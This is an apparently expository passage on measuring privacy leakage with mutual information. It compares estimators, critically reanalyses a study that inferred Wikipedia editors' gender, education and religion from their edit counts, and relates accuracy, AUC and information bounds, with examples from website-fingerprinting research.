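*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators and found that none was best in every case. The seven were two nearest-neighbour methods (KSG, from Kraskov and colleagues, and WKL), two versions of MINE, two versions of MINDE, and InfoNCE. MINDE learns the distribution of the data with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The nearest-neighbour methods did best with few dimensions, low mutual information and small samples. MINDE did better with many dimensions and high mutual information, but needed more data.

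One experiment used pairs of photographs that shared a known amount of information about their subject, from 0 to 2.3 nats. A separate network first condensed each photograph to 16 or 512 numbers. The table gives the range of errors for six of the estimators.

| Estimator | Error with 16 numbers (nats) | Error with 512 numbers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00–0.01 | Exceeded the time limit |
| WKL | 0.00–2.30 | Exceeded the time limit |
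| MINE | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.05 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.07–0.23 | Numerically unstable |
| MINDE-J | 4.06–6.50 | Numerically unstable |

WKL's error equalled the true information at every level, as it would for a method that always returned zero. MINDE-J was wrong by more than 4 nats even when the photographs shared no information. An analyst using WKL could have missed a complete disclosure, and one using MINDE-J could have reported a large disclosure that did not exist.

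Condensing the data beforehand made a large difference. On uncondensed images of digits, the same version of MINE was wrong by 0.24 to 0.40 nats whenever the true mutual information was above zero. Foresti and colleagues therefore recommend condensing the data even for neural estimators. In a privacy study, however, an estimate from condensed data can miss something that the full record reveals.

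The 2025 and 2026 studies mostly tested much larger amounts of information than a single behavioural feature is likely to reveal. An interval of ±0.12 bits is narrow around 3.13 bits, but 0.12 bits is more than twice the 0.053 bits in the example of busy and quiet halves. Smaller amounts also take more data to detect. In a simplified model by Abdelaleem and colleagues, halving a weak signal roughly doubles the number of observations needed to detect it.

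Even a perfect estimator would leave some uncertainty because, as Foresti and colleagues point out, mutual information is an average of gains that can vary greatly from one observation to another. In the example of the two halves, the gains have a standard deviation of 0.38 bits. Even if an analyst knew each person's exact gain, an average over 100 people would have a standard error of 0.038 bits, nearly as large as the mutual information itself. With 6,936 people, the standard error would be 0.005 bits. A nearest-neighbour method that handles ties is a sensible first choice for a binary attribute and one or a few features, but the sample still has to be large.

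### Estimating information transfer

Nearest-neighbour methods can also estimate information transfer. *Learning non-parametric Markov networks with mutual information* (2017) describes a version for conditional mutual information by Vejmelka and Paluš. It finds each person's k-th neighbour using the history, the new period and Y together. It then counts how many people are within that distance on the history alone (n_h), on the history and the new period (n_hx), and on the history and Y (n_hy):

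I(Y;X_t|X_1:t-1) ≈ ψ(k) + average of [ψ(n_h + 1) − ψ(n_hx + 1) − ψ(n_hy + 1)] nats

*Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the approach to data that combine categories, such as gender, with continuous measurements, such as time spent editing. Researchers also use nearest neighbours to estimate transfer entropy. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) did this to study grokking, in which a model's accuracy on new data jumps long after it has fitted its training data.

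Any estimator of mutual information can be used to estimate the transfer as the difference I(Y;X_1:t) − I(Y;X_1:t-1). But the two estimates have different errors because the longer history has more features, so the difference can be negative or show a false burst.

Long histories are still a problem without bins. After twelve quarters, even a single count per quarter gives twelve dimensions. An analyst could summarise the history, for example as total edits so far and edits in the last quarter, but this has the same drawback as conditioning on the previous quarter alone.

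Nearest neighbours also partly solve the problem of shuffling labels when every history is unique, because the analyst can swap attributes among people with similar histories. This preserves most of what the past reveals about attributes while breaking the link between attributes and the new quarter. The method becomes unreliable when even the most similar histories differ substantially.

### What to report

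Because the same data can give very different results with different methods, a figure for leakage needs enough detail for readers to judge and repeat it:

- **Estimator:** the method, the software and version, and whether the result is in bits or nats.
- **Settings:** the value of k, the bandwidth, or the network and its stopping rule; how the analyst chose them; and any transformation, compression or treatment of ties.
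- **Sample size:** the number of people with each value of Y, the number of features, and how many people the analyst held out. Twelve quarters from one person do not count as twelve people.
- **Baseline:** the shuffled-label result from the complete procedure, including any tuning or training, since tuning can create false information of its own.
- **Interval:** the range of uncertainty, with estimates from smaller parts of the data and, for a neural network, from several random starting points. Sampling people with replacement is unsuitable for nearest-neighbour methods because the copies are at distance zero from one another.

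## The Wikipedia study: thirteen years of edits and three private traits

Wikipedia publishes a record of every edit, so researchers can follow the same people's behaviour for years. Rizoiu and colleagues used this record to test whether edit counts alone reveal an editor's gender, education and religion, and whether they reveal more as the record grows. They trained a classifier for all three traits, and for gender they also estimated conditional entropy, instantaneous mutual information and information transfer. The classifier results are more reliable, because the information estimates probably come from tables with too few people per cell.

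### The editors and their records

The data cover the English Wikipedia from January 2001 to July 2013. Many editors have a user page, and some add labels to it that give their location, profession, religion or other personal facts. The researchers kept only registered editors with at least one such label. This left 117,523 editors, who had made 188,805,088 edits to about 22 million pages, an average of roughly 1,600 each.

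The Wikipedia study examines three traits that people tend to regard as private, chosen over languages or location. Gender labels were available for 6,936 editors, education labels (undergraduate, graduate or PhD) for 9,224, and religion labels (Christian, atheist, Muslim or Jewish) for 7,685. Men made up 71.9% of the editors with a gender label, so H(Y) for gender is 0.857 bits, almost the same as on the example website.

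The features contain no text, only the number of edits a person made in each quarter to each type of page. Six basic categories record the purpose of the page:

- articles
- discussions about articles
- user pages
- messages to other users
- community pages
- infrastructure, such as templates and categories

Another 23 categories record the theme, such as Mathematics, Health or Belief. Wikipedia's pages belong to categories, which in turn belong to broader ones. The researchers counted each edit towards every main theme they could reach by moving up these levels, so one edit could count towards several themes.

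The analysis of private traits covers 26 quarters, starting in January 2007 to ensure enough editors. "Early" in the results means early in this period. By the first quarter, someone who joined in 2003 had already been editing for several years. For people who joined after the period began, a flag marks the quarters before they arrived, so the classifier can distinguish them from established editors who were taking a break.

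Average behaviour differed between groups. Articles received 59% of men's edits and 48% of women's. Editors with a PhD were more active in Science, Mathematics and Technology, while Muslim editors paid more attention to Belief, Language and Law. Some differences changed over time. Until 2009, women made a larger share of their edits on user pages than men did, but the pattern then reversed. An observer who learned it in 2007 and still relied on it in 2012 would have made worse guesses. Mutual information would not reveal the reversal, because it measures how strong an association is, not its direction.

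### Prediction improved as the record grew

For each quarter t, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the editors' histories up to that point, X_1:t. This model adds up weighted feature values and converts the total into a probability. Their version penalises large weights and drops features that help little. They trained it on a random two thirds of the editors, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with new random splits (the paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in others). They turned education and religion into yes-or-no questions, such as "Christian or not", which made eight questions in all.

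AUC rose over time for almost every trait, and the rise was nearly linear for gender, being an undergraduate and being Muslim. The table gives the p-value for the difference between the first and last quarters, the probability of a difference at least that large if there had been no real change. The last column covers editors who had stopped editing.

| Trait | Share of labelled editors | p-value for the rise in AUC | AUC kept rising for editors who had left |
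|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 71.9% | below 0.001 | No |
| Undergraduate | 42.0% | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Graduate | 49.3% | below 0.001 | No |
| PhD | 8.6% | 0.015 | No |
| Atheist | 32.4% | 0.001 | No |
| Christian | 45.1% | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Jewish | 10.7% | 0.11 | No |
| Muslim | 11.6% | below 0.001 | No |

These p-values probably overstate the evidence. The test treats each random split as a separate experiment, but all the splits reuse the same editors, so more splits would make the p-values smaller without adding any editors. The upward trend over many quarters is more convincing than any one p-value, although the result for PhDs is weak and the result for Jewish editors is compatible with no change.

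Adding the 23 themes improved the prediction of gender in every quarter but hardly affected the trend. The AUC series with and without themes had a correlation of 0.973. Rizoiu and colleagues speculated from this that growing privacy loss is intrinsic to the online environment and does not depend on how researchers describe the data, which goes further than the correlation supports. The larger set of features includes the smaller one, and both models used the same people and quarters. Any two series that rise steadily will also be highly correlated, whatever the causes.

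### What the information measures gave for gender

The researchers computed the information measures separately for each type of edit. They ranked the types by H(Y|X_1:T), where T is the last quarter, and article edits ranked first. They then plotted the three highest-ranked types over time.

The instantaneous mutual information, I(Y;X_t), stayed almost constant until close to the end of the period, while information transfer was high at first and then fell rapidly. Taken alone, a quarter's edits in 2011 revealed about as much about gender as a quarter's edits in 2007, but they added little for an observer who already had the edits from earlier quarters.

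Rizoiu and colleagues concluded that later edits tend to be less harmful because most of what they reveal is already known. This is plausible, since people with stable habits reveal the same things every quarter. But the conclusion applies only to observers who have the earlier records.

The researchers also compared a fixed population, which contained only editors active in the first quarter of 2007, with an open population that also admitted newcomers. In the fixed population, transfer fell to virtually zero, and the remaining uncertainty about gender dropped quickly and then levelled off. In the open population, transfer settled at a small positive level and the uncertainty continued to fall slowly.

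AUC followed a similar pattern, rising early and then flattening in the fixed population, but it was higher in the open population and kept improving. The researchers attributed the difference to new editors, who they concluded had contributed more to the growing loss of privacy than further activity by existing editors.

This conclusion matters to established editors because it means that other people's activity can expose them. But the comparison does not establish it, because newcomers appear in both the training data and the test data. Newcomers may help the classifier recognise established editors, or they may be easier to classify themselves. The date of joining might even be a clue to gender, since the number of active women began to fall earlier than the number of active men. A cleaner experiment would train one classifier with newcomers and one without, then test both on the same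 established editors.

### Editors who had left

The study came closest to such an experiment when it analysed people who had edited before January 2008 and then stopped. Their records could not grow, yet the classifier became better at identifying the undergraduates and the Christians among them. The improvement for undergraduates slowed in later years, and prediction of the other six traits did not improve. The paper's abstract states that prediction improved for editors who had left, without limiting the claim to these two traits.

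Information transfer for these editors was necessarily zero after they left. They all made zero edits in every later quarter, and a feature with the same value for everyone cannot distinguish between them.

Prediction can improve without new information about a person because part of an observer's log loss is the penalty for misestimating the true probabilities. H(Y|X) stopped changing when the editors left, but the observer could still reduce this penalty by learning from other people's data how to interpret the old records. The study measured AUC rather than log loss, but the same reasoning applies.

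The classifier's weights changed in a way that fits this explanation. At first, the model for undergraduates gave no weight to the number of article edits in the second and third quarters of 2007. Later models gave these counts steadily more weight and gave edits to user pages less. Rizoiu and colleagues suggested that the classifier had learned from people who were active both before and after January 2008.

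Data from later quarters may have helped indirectly. It added no new examples of how edits in 2007 go together with education, because everyone who edited in 2007 was already in the dataset by the end of that year, and later newcomers had no counts for 2007. But once the model could use the later behaviour of people who stayed, it may have been able to fit the 2007 weights to those who left. A larger dataset may also have led the fitting procedure to choose a weaker penalty, which would bring back features it had previously dropped. The paper does not test either explanation.

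In both cases, leaving a website stops a person's record from growing but does not prevent an observer from making better use of what is already there.

### Could counting bias explain the early burst?

The transfer curve for the fixed population has the same shape as the false burst that the plug-in estimator produced for behaviour unrelated to gender. The paper names the infotheo package and explains that counts are divided into bins, but it does not report the number of bins, the choice of estimator or a shuffled-label baseline.

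Meyer dates version 1.2.0.1 of infotheo to July 2014, before the study appeared, so the defaults described earlier probably applied. If the researchers kept those defaults, and if counts were spread evenly over the bins, a history of only three quarters would have about as many cells as there were people. The full analysis used histories of up to 26 quarters. By comparison, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, whom the study cites for its measure, limited each history to three yes-or-no facts and subtracted an estimate of the bias.

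The method and the shape of the curves therefore give reason to suspect that counting bias produced part of the burst, but they do not prove that the estimates are wrong. Many editors had quarters with no edits, and many had stable habits. Both would make a false burst smaller and later. Still, the same bias could explain several other results.

The first is the small positive transfer in the open population. Newcomers arrive with identical blank histories, which then diverge until nearly everyone's is unique, so each group of newcomers produces its own false burst of transfer. Suppose that 2% of editors join every quarter, all of them eventually have unique histories, and behaviour is unrelated to gender. The plug-in estimator would then give a false transfer of about 0.02 × 0.857, or 0.017 bits, in every quarter.

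The ranking of features could also be distorted, because frequently used features produce more distinct histories. Imagine two types of edit that are both unrelated to gender. If 90% of editors had a unique history for the first type and 40% for the second, and everyone else shared a history with many others, the estimates would be about 0.77 bits of information about gender for the first and 0.34 for the second. Article edits are by far the most common type, and broad themes such as Life and Society cover a great many pages, so these features could have ranked highest simply because they are used so often. The order was almost identical in the fixed population, but the same features were common there too, so this does not show whether they ranked highest because they are common or because they reveal more.

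The paper lends this some support. Rizoiu and colleagues warn that the absolute values for the fixed and open populations are not comparable because the populations differ in size. Size alone would not change the true mutual information, which depends on who is in the population, but it does change plug-in estimates because of the bias.

The estimates of instantaneous information are much more reliable, because the bias for a single quarter is tiny at this sample size. The finding that later edits, taken alone, reveal as much as earlier ones is therefore better supported than the finding that they add almost nothing to what the earlier ones reveal.

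The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation comes from the classifier. Memorising unique histories doesn't help classify people outside the training data, so counting bias cannot explain a rise in AUC on held-out editors. In the fixed population, AUC rose early and then levelled off. The difference between the first and last quarters had a p-value of about 0.0001, subject to the same caveat about repeated splits. The number of editors did not grow, so newcomers cannot explain the improvement either. The first few quarters must have added some real information about gender.

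This supports the general idea of diminishing returns, but not the size or timing of the burst. The classifier used six types of edit at once, while each transfer curve used one. AUC also depends on the order of the scores and does not translate directly into bits. It may even have levelled off because each quarter added features while the number of editors stayed the same. The model then had more weights to estimate from the same people, so it could have missed real information in later quarters.

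This possibility matters because counting bias would hide the same information. Once most histories are unique, the estimated transfer is close to zero even if later edits reveal a great deal. The reassuring claim that later edits do little further harm is therefore the one most vulnerable to this bias.

### A reanalysis that could decide

The researchers published their data, so anyone can check. One file for each quarter from January 2002 gives every editor's total number of edits of each type up to that point, together with any declared traits. Subtracting each file from the next gives the quarterly counts. Four analyses would settle most of the question:

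1. **Shuffle the labels.** Compute the shuffled-label baseline for the transfer curve with the original settings. If it shows a burst of similar height, the original burst is mostly bias.
2. **Use fewer bins.** Three bins per quarter (no edits, few and many) would give 81 possible histories after four quarters. For 6,936 editors, the bias formula then predicts about 0.008 bits of false information in total. After six quarters it predicts about 0.08 bits, so this method suits the early burst but not the whole period. The bias would be larger in the fixed population, which has fewer people.
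3. **Measure transfer by prediction.** Fit one classifier to X_1:t-1 and another to X_1:t, and compare their log loss on held-out editors. The drop in log loss estimates the transfer, and unique histories cannot inflate it. A poor classifier can still make it too low.
4. **Rank the features again.** Compare each feature with its own shuffled baseline, using bins coarse enough to keep that baseline well below H(Y).

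If people mostly repeat the same evidence, transfer should start at the instantaneous level and then fall. If the original burst rises above that level, it would need another explanation, either counting bias or quarters that reveal more together than separately.

The researchers' reading is correct if the three-bin estimates and the held-out log loss both show large early gains that then shrink. If the gains are spread more evenly over the years, later edits reveal more about private traits than the published curves suggest.

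### Editors who declare their traits

Every editor in the analysis had already made the trait public, so the study measures how well behaviour predicts gender among people who declare it, not among those who don't, whose privacy is at stake. Rizoiu and colleagues acknowledge that editors who declare a trait may care less about privacy and may behave differently.

The two groups seem to differ. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation's latest survey found that 14% of editors worldwide identified as women, half the share in the study. The comparison is rough because the survey covered a later period and wasn't limited to the English edition. The base rate still affects every information measure. With 14% women and 86% men, H(Y) is 0.584 bits instead of 0.857. In the earlier example of busy and quiet halves, the same habits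 would reveal 0.031 bits about gender instead of 0.053.

People who declare personal facts also tend to edit more. *Jointly They Edit* (Neff, Laniado and colleagues, 2013) examined 1,390 editors who expressed support for the Democratic or Republican party on their user pages. About three quarters had made more than 50 edits, and about a quarter had made more than 1,000. They were much more active than registered editors in general and had usually joined earlier. Longer and fuller histories give an observer more evidence, so results for such people may exaggerate what a casual editor's record reveals.

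The link between a trait and the choice of topics may also be stronger among people who state the trait publicly. The Democrats and Republicans in that study favoured political articles, particularly those about their own side. But *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found only weak correlations between the ideology editors reported when asked and the topics they edited. It describes editors who report such facts on their user pages as "a narrow and biased sample". The same could be true of religion. Someone who puts a Muslim or atheist label on their page may be more inclined to edit articles about belief than someone with the same views and no label.

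Aaron Halfaker, a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, raised this objection when Rizoiu, the study's first author, presented it to the Wikipedia community in March 2016. In a post about the discussion, Rizoiu proposed large surveys of editors as a remedy, since the same methods would work with survey answers instead of labels. But surveys have their own selection problem. In Johnson and colleagues' best example, 118 of the 500 invited editors responded.

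Brückner, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2021), in *Inferring Sociodemographic Attributes of Wikipedia Editors*, inferred the same traits from the text that editors write about themselves on their user pages instead of from counts of edits. They collected about 1.7 million pages and took their labels from badges on the page, categories such as "Female Wikipedians", and public account settings. Nearly 149,000 editors had disclosed a gender, and 16% of them were women. The researchers trained several classifiers on 80% of the labelled editors and tested them on the rest.

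The best classifier used BERT, a language model that represents words in the context of the surrounding text. It was right about gender for 90% of editors, compared with 84% for always guessing "man". When it predicted "woman" it was right 82% of the time, but it missed half of the women. It was right about education for 61% of editors, but one of the three classes made up more than half of the labels. On religion, which had four classes, it was right for 57%. These gains are modest, given that people wrote the text about themselves and could mention a trait outright.

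Brückner and colleagues expect their classifiers to do worse on editors in general, for the same reason as in the 2016 study. They also applied the gender classifier to editors who had not disclosed a gender. Counting only predictions made with at least 95% confidence, it labelled 10% of them as women. That figure may reflect the classifier's errors more than the editors' actual genders, because the classifier had missed many women in the test.

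Brückner and colleagues mainly warn that disclosure affects other people. Each editor who declares a trait adds a training example, which helps an observer infer that trait for editors who keep it private. Staying silent does not prevent this if enough others disclose. They suggest that editors could write less about themselves or stop using badges, which provide ready-made labels, and that the community could reconsider whether it needs user pages.

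Removing badges would also make it harder to train a classifier on edit counts, but the counts would remain. Rizoiu suggests laws that let people erase their recorded activity, or replacing an editor's identifier in the public data with random noise on request. The effect of the second measure depends on how Wikipedia applies it. One random identifier per person would hide the username, which the classifier never used, but leave the editing history intact. A new identifier for each edit would prevent an observer from adding up a person's edits from the identifiers alone, which would remove the quarterly counts that all of these inferences depend on.

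## Why accuracy and information can disagree

Knowing whether a member was in the busy or the quiet half last quarter reveals 0.053 bits about gender but does not help anyone guess gender more accurately. Men make up 84% of half a and 60% of half b, so "man" is the best guess in both. That guess is right for 72% of members, with or without the feature. Log loss reflects the change in the observer's probabilities, but accuracy changes only if the guess does.

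### Evidence that leaves the guess unchanged

Suppose again that each member falls into one half or the other anew each quarter, with probabilities that depend only on gender. The table shows what an observer gains as the history grows.

| Quarters seen | Information so far (bits) | Best possible accuracy | History for which "woman" is the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.0% | None |
| 1 | 0.053 | 72.0% | None |
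| 2 | 0.102 | 73.8% | Half b both times |
| 3 | 0.148 | 77.0% | Half b all three times |
| 4 | 0.190 | 77.1% | Half b all four times |

After two quarters, 14.3 women and 12.5 men of every 100 members have been in half b both times. The best guess for these members switches to "woman", which adds 1.8 correct guesses per 100 members. After three quarters, 10.2 women and 5.2 men have always been in half b, and the gain over the base rate grows to 5 per 100. The fourth quarter adds almost nothing to accuracy because the next group for which the best guess could switch, members with three quarters in half b and one in half a, still contains slightly more men than women.

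Every quarter in this example provides equally strong evidence, and the information grows almost steadily. Someone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the first and fourth quarters caused no privacy loss and that the third caused most of it.

A feature can reveal much more than 0.053 bits without affecting accuracy. Suppose that 44 of every 100 members, all of them men, use a certain editing tool, and that the other 56 are evenly split between men and women. Knowing who uses the tool removes 0.295 bits, more than a third of the initial uncertainty, but the best accuracy is still 72%. Tool use reveals the gender of 44% of members with certainty, and for each of the others it raises the probability of being a woman from 0.28 to 0.5.

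No guess based on X can beat the base rate when the mutual information is zero. A classifier that reliably beats the base rate on new people therefore shows that the behaviour reveals something about the attribute.

### Bounds on the error rate

Two inequalities limit how far apart accuracy and information can be. Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, applies to any way of guessing Y from X. If a share e of the guesses are wrong and Y has k possible values, then:

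H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(k − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities e and 1 − e. The right-hand side adds up the information that someone who knew the guess might still need. Learning whether the guess was wrong provides h(e) bits, and if it was, learning which of the other k − 1 values was true provides at most log₂(k − 1) more bits.

With two values, a wrong guess leaves only one alternative, so the last term is zero. For the busy and quiet halves, h(e) must be at least 0.803, which makes e at least 0.245, so no classifier that uses only this feature can be right more than about 75.5% of the time.

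The Hellman–Raviv bound, from a 1970 paper by Martin Hellman and Josef Raviv, limits the error of the best possible guess from above:

e ≤ H(Y|X) / 2

If the less likely value of a binary attribute has probability p given a value of X, the best guess is wrong with probability p. The entropy curve h(p) is never below the line 2p between p = 0 and p = ½, so p is at most h(p)/2. Averaging over the values of X shows that the best guess's error rate is at most half the conditional entropy. This bound also holds for attributes with more than two values.

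For the two halves, the upper bound is 0.803/2, or about 0.401. The mutual information thus limits the lowest possible error to between 0.245 and 0.401, and its actual value is 0.28. The upper bound is not useful here, since an observer who always answers "man" is wrong only 28% of the time. For the editing tool, H(Y|X) is 0.56 bits, so the upper bound is exactly 0.28.

With equal numbers of men and women, any information improves the best guess. H(Y) is 1 bit, so the bound becomes e ≤ ½ − I(Y;X)/2, which means accuracy is at least ½ + I(Y;X)/2. The same habits that left accuracy at 72% on the website with unequal numbers of men and women would raise it from 50% to 65% on one with equal numbers.

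Some researchers treat accuracy and mutual information as nearly interchangeable. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) studied methods that identify which pixels an image classifier relies on. One way to test such a method is to remove the pixels it selects, retrain the classifier and measure how much accuracy falls. They analysed this test using mutual information in place of the best attainable accuracy, because higher information "almost always leads to higher accuracy". They acknowledged that information sets only upper and lower bounds on accuracy, and illustrated the bounds for two equally common classes. The substitution is much less reliable when base rates are uneven, as they often are for private attributes.

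### What AUC repairs

AUC does reflect the first quarter's evidence. If we pick a woman and a man at random from the website, the woman is in half b and the man in half a 41.7% of the time, and they are in the same half 46.4% of the time. If we count ties as half, the feature ranks the woman as more likely to be a woman in 64.9% of pairs, which is an AUC of 0.65. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer gets 0.5, however uneven the base rates are. This makes AUC better than accuracy for comparing traits as different as gender and a minority religion, as Rizoiu and colleagues did for Wikipedia's editors.

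However, because AUC ignores base rates, it cannot measure how much uncertainty the behaviour removes. If members of a group have the same habits as the women in the example, and non-members the same habits as the men, the AUC is 0.65 whatever the group's size. But the mutual information falls from 0.066 bits when the group is half the population to 0.011 bits when it is 4.3%.

Features can also have the same AUC and the same base rates but reveal different amounts of information. Suppose 30% of the women edit a page that no man ever edits, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The AUC is again 0.65, but the feature carries 0.17 bits, about three times as much as the busy and quiet halves, and it raises accuracy from 72% to 80.4%. AUC averages over all pairs of one woman and one man, so it does not distinguish certainty about some women from weak evidence about all of them.

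Finally, AUC does not depend on whether the probabilities are realistic. The overconfident observer described earlier had a worse log loss than if they had ignored the feature, but they still rank people in the right order, so their AUC is also 0.65.

### Two scores of about 0.9

The Wikipedia study also contains scores that do depend on base rates. In a supplement, Rizoiu and colleagues adjusted each classifier's threshold until its precision equalled its recall, and reported that shared value. For the last quarter, the value was 0.913 for "jewish" and 0.900 for "muslim". They wrote that these traits and gender could be inferred particularly accurately.

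Such a score is easier to interpret when compared with guessing. Precision equals recall when the classifier gives the label to as many people as the group contains. If it chooses those people at random, both measures equal the group's share of the population. Guessing would therefore score 0.107 for Jewish editors and 0.893 for editors who are not Jewish, and the second figure is close to the reported 0.913.

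The religion scores therefore appear to be for editors without the trait. This interpretation comes from recalculating the published table, as the study does not specify the group. Guessing would give each group a score equal to its share in the table below.

| Trait | Share with the trait | Share without it | Reported score | Group the score appears to describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 0.107 | 0.893 | 0.913 | Without |
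| Muslim | 0.116 | 0.884 | 0.900 | Without |
| Atheist | 0.324 | 0.676 | 0.693 | Without |
| Christian | 0.451 | 0.549 | 0.555 | Without |
| Male | 0.719 | 0.281 | 0.791 | With |
| Undergraduate | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.535 | With |
| Graduate | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.607 | With |
| PhD | 0.086 | 0.914 | 0.175 | With |

All four religion scores are between 0.006 and 0.020 above the share of editors without the trait, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the scores described editors with the trait. The gender score fits men, whom the classifier identified somewhat better than guessing would. The education scores fit editors with the trait. For example, the PhD score of 0.175 is about twice what guessing would achieve for PhD holders, but far below the 0.914 it would achieve for everyone else.

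The supplement allows a second check. It reports the F-measure, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), at whichever threshold makes it highest. A classifier that puts everyone in a group with share s has a precision of s and a recall of 1, so its F-measure is 2s/(1 + s). For editors without the trait, this gives:

| Trait | Everyone labelled "without" | Everyone labelled "with" | Reported F-measure |
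|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 0.943 | 0.193 | 0.952 |
| Muslim | 0.938 | 0.208 | 0.937 |
| Atheist | 0.807 | 0.489 | 0.796 |
| Christian | 0.709 | 0.622 | 0.704 |

The reported values again closely match what labelling every editor as lacking the trait would achieve. They also varied by no more than about 0.001 between random splits of the data, as expected if the best threshold put nearly everyone in one group. Three of the values are slightly below that level. A search for the highest value should have prevented this, but the share of editors without the trait may have differed a little between the test data and the table.

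The change over time also suggests that the score for "muslim" describes non-Muslims. The score fell slightly while the AUC for the same trait rose significantly. Rizoiu and colleagues attributed the fall to the growing number of active Muslim editors. As a group grows, its members become easier to find by guessing and non-members become harder to find, so this explanation works only if the score describes non-Muslims.

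If this interpretation is right, the table also shows how well the classifier found the minorities. At the threshold behind the 0.913, it wrongly labelled 8.7% of the non-Jewish editors as Jewish, which is 7.8% of all editors. It labelled 10.7% of all editors as Jewish, so it was right about the remaining 2.9%. The classifier therefore found about 27% of the Jewish editors, and about 27% of its "Jewish" labels were right. The same calculation gives 24% for Muslims, 36% for atheists and 46% for Christians.

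The first two figures are more than double what guessing would achieve, so editing reveals something about whether someone belongs to these religions. But the classifier was wrong about roughly three of every four people it labelled as Jewish or Muslim, a much higher error rate than a score of 0.9 suggests.

### Recognising websites from encrypted traffic

Research on website fingerprinting compares accuracy and information most directly. In website fingerprinting, an observer uses someone's encrypted traffic to try to work out which site they are visiting. The observer might be an internet provider or the first relay in Tor, a network that passes traffic through three relays so that no single relay knows both the user and the site. Encryption hides the packets' content but not their number, timing or direction. Here Y is the site, and X is one or more features of the traffic.

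For *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Li, Guo and Hopper recorded 211,219 visits to about 2,200 sites over Tor and computed 3,043 features drawn from earlier research. In their main experiment, the user visited one of 100 popular sites, all equally likely, and the observer knew the list. H(Y) was therefore log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

Some features separated sites much better than others. Visits to Google's German site took 700 to 1,000 packets and visits to Facebook took 1,100 to 1,600, so the packet count alone could distinguish the two sites. Their loading times overlapped almost completely, at 3 to 20 seconds for Google and 5 to 20 seconds for Facebook.

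To turn such differences into bits, Li, Guo and Hopper built a kernel-based estimator called WeFDE, which uses a separate bandwidth for each observation. This matters for defended traffic, because a defence that keeps every connection open for at least a set time produces many identical durations and a few longer ones. Estimating thousands of features jointly needed more steps:

1. Remove features that largely duplicate others.
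2. Keep the 100 most informative of those that remain.
3. Put strongly related features into the same group, which gave six groups, and fit a joint density to each.
4. Multiply the densities, on the assumption that the groups are independent once the site is known.
5. Draw 5,000 random examples from the fitted densities and average the uncertainty about the site that remains.

The most informative single feature, the rounded number of outgoing packets, revealed 3.45 bits, equivalent to reducing 100 equally likely sites to about nine. More than half of the features revealed less than 1 bit each, and the best timing feature revealed 1.43. Together, the features revealed 6.63 bits, almost all the information needed to identify the site.

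The information from a single feature hardly changed when the researchers increased the list to 500 or 1,000 sites, but accuracy would fall. A feature that provides 3.45 bits narrows 100 candidates to the equivalent of nine, and 1,000 to about 91, so a single guess is much more likely to be wrong with the longer list.

In a more realistic experiment, the observer wanted to know only whether the user had visited one of a set of monitored sites and, if so, which. The total was between 1.62 and 1.82 bits, and it fell as the researchers added more unmonitored sites. Adding these sites lowered H(Y), so there was less to reveal, and the drop does not mean that the traffic had become harder to recognise.

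### How reliable the estimator was

Li, Guo and Hopper considered the nearest-neighbour estimator by Kraskov and colleagues but rejected it because it gave only about 2 bits in total for the 100 sites. This was far too low. Attacks of the time recognised more than 90% of visits, and by Fano's inequality an error rate of 10% over 100 sites requires at least 5.5 bits. The estimator cannot handle a categorical variable such as the site, and a later study used Ross's version instead.

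The kernel estimator also made errors. The rounded count of outgoing packets appeared to reveal 3.45 bits, but the exact count appeared to reveal only 3.26. Li, Guo and Hopper took the increase as confirmation that rounding helps attackers. Rounding may well help an attacker who has few examples to learn from, but by the data processing inequality it cannot add information, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

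Resampling the visits gave 90% confidence intervals narrower than 0.178 bits for the most informative features, but the estimates could still be biased. The joint method could overestimate the total for two reasons. It treats related groups as independent, which counts overlapping evidence more than once. It also draws its random examples from the fitted densities rather than from new visits, so it measures how distinct those densities are, even if they describe real traffic badly.

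### From 0.06 to 6.36 bits at 5% accuracy

Researchers usually judged defences against fingerprinting by how much they reduced a classifier's accuracy. Li, Guo and Hopper objected that accuracy counts every wrong answer the same, even if the observer has narrowed 100 sites to two. They derived how much leaked information this measure can miss.

Suppose there are n sites and a classifier recognises each with accuracy α. The information that its guess carries about the site is H(guess) − H(guess|site). For visits to one site, the uncertainty about the guess includes h(α) for whether it is right. The rest depends on how the classifier distributes its mistakes:

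- If it always confuses the site with one particular other site, a wrong guess adds no further uncertainty. The information is then at its maximum, H(guess) − h(α).
- If it spreads its mistakes evenly over the other n − 1 sites, each wrong guess adds log₂(n − 1) bits of uncertainty, and wrong guesses make up a share 1 − α. The information is then at its minimum.

The difference between the two is:

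(1 − α) · log₂(n − 1)

With 100 equally likely sites and an accuracy of 5%, the maximum leakage is 6.64 − 0.29, or about 6.36 bits. The gap between the maximum and minimum is 0.95 × 6.63, or 6.30 bits, so the minimum is about 0.06 bits. At 95% accuracy the gap is only 0.33 bits. High accuracy therefore guarantees high leakage, but leakage can be high or low when accuracy is low.

However, the maximum describes an odd situation. If a classifier confuses each site with one particular other site 95% of the time, an observer who knows this can replace each answer with the site it usually stands for and be right 95% of the time. Veicht, Renggli and Barradas (2022) made this objection in general form in *DeepSE-WF*, arguing that the upper limit is not tight for the best possible classifier.

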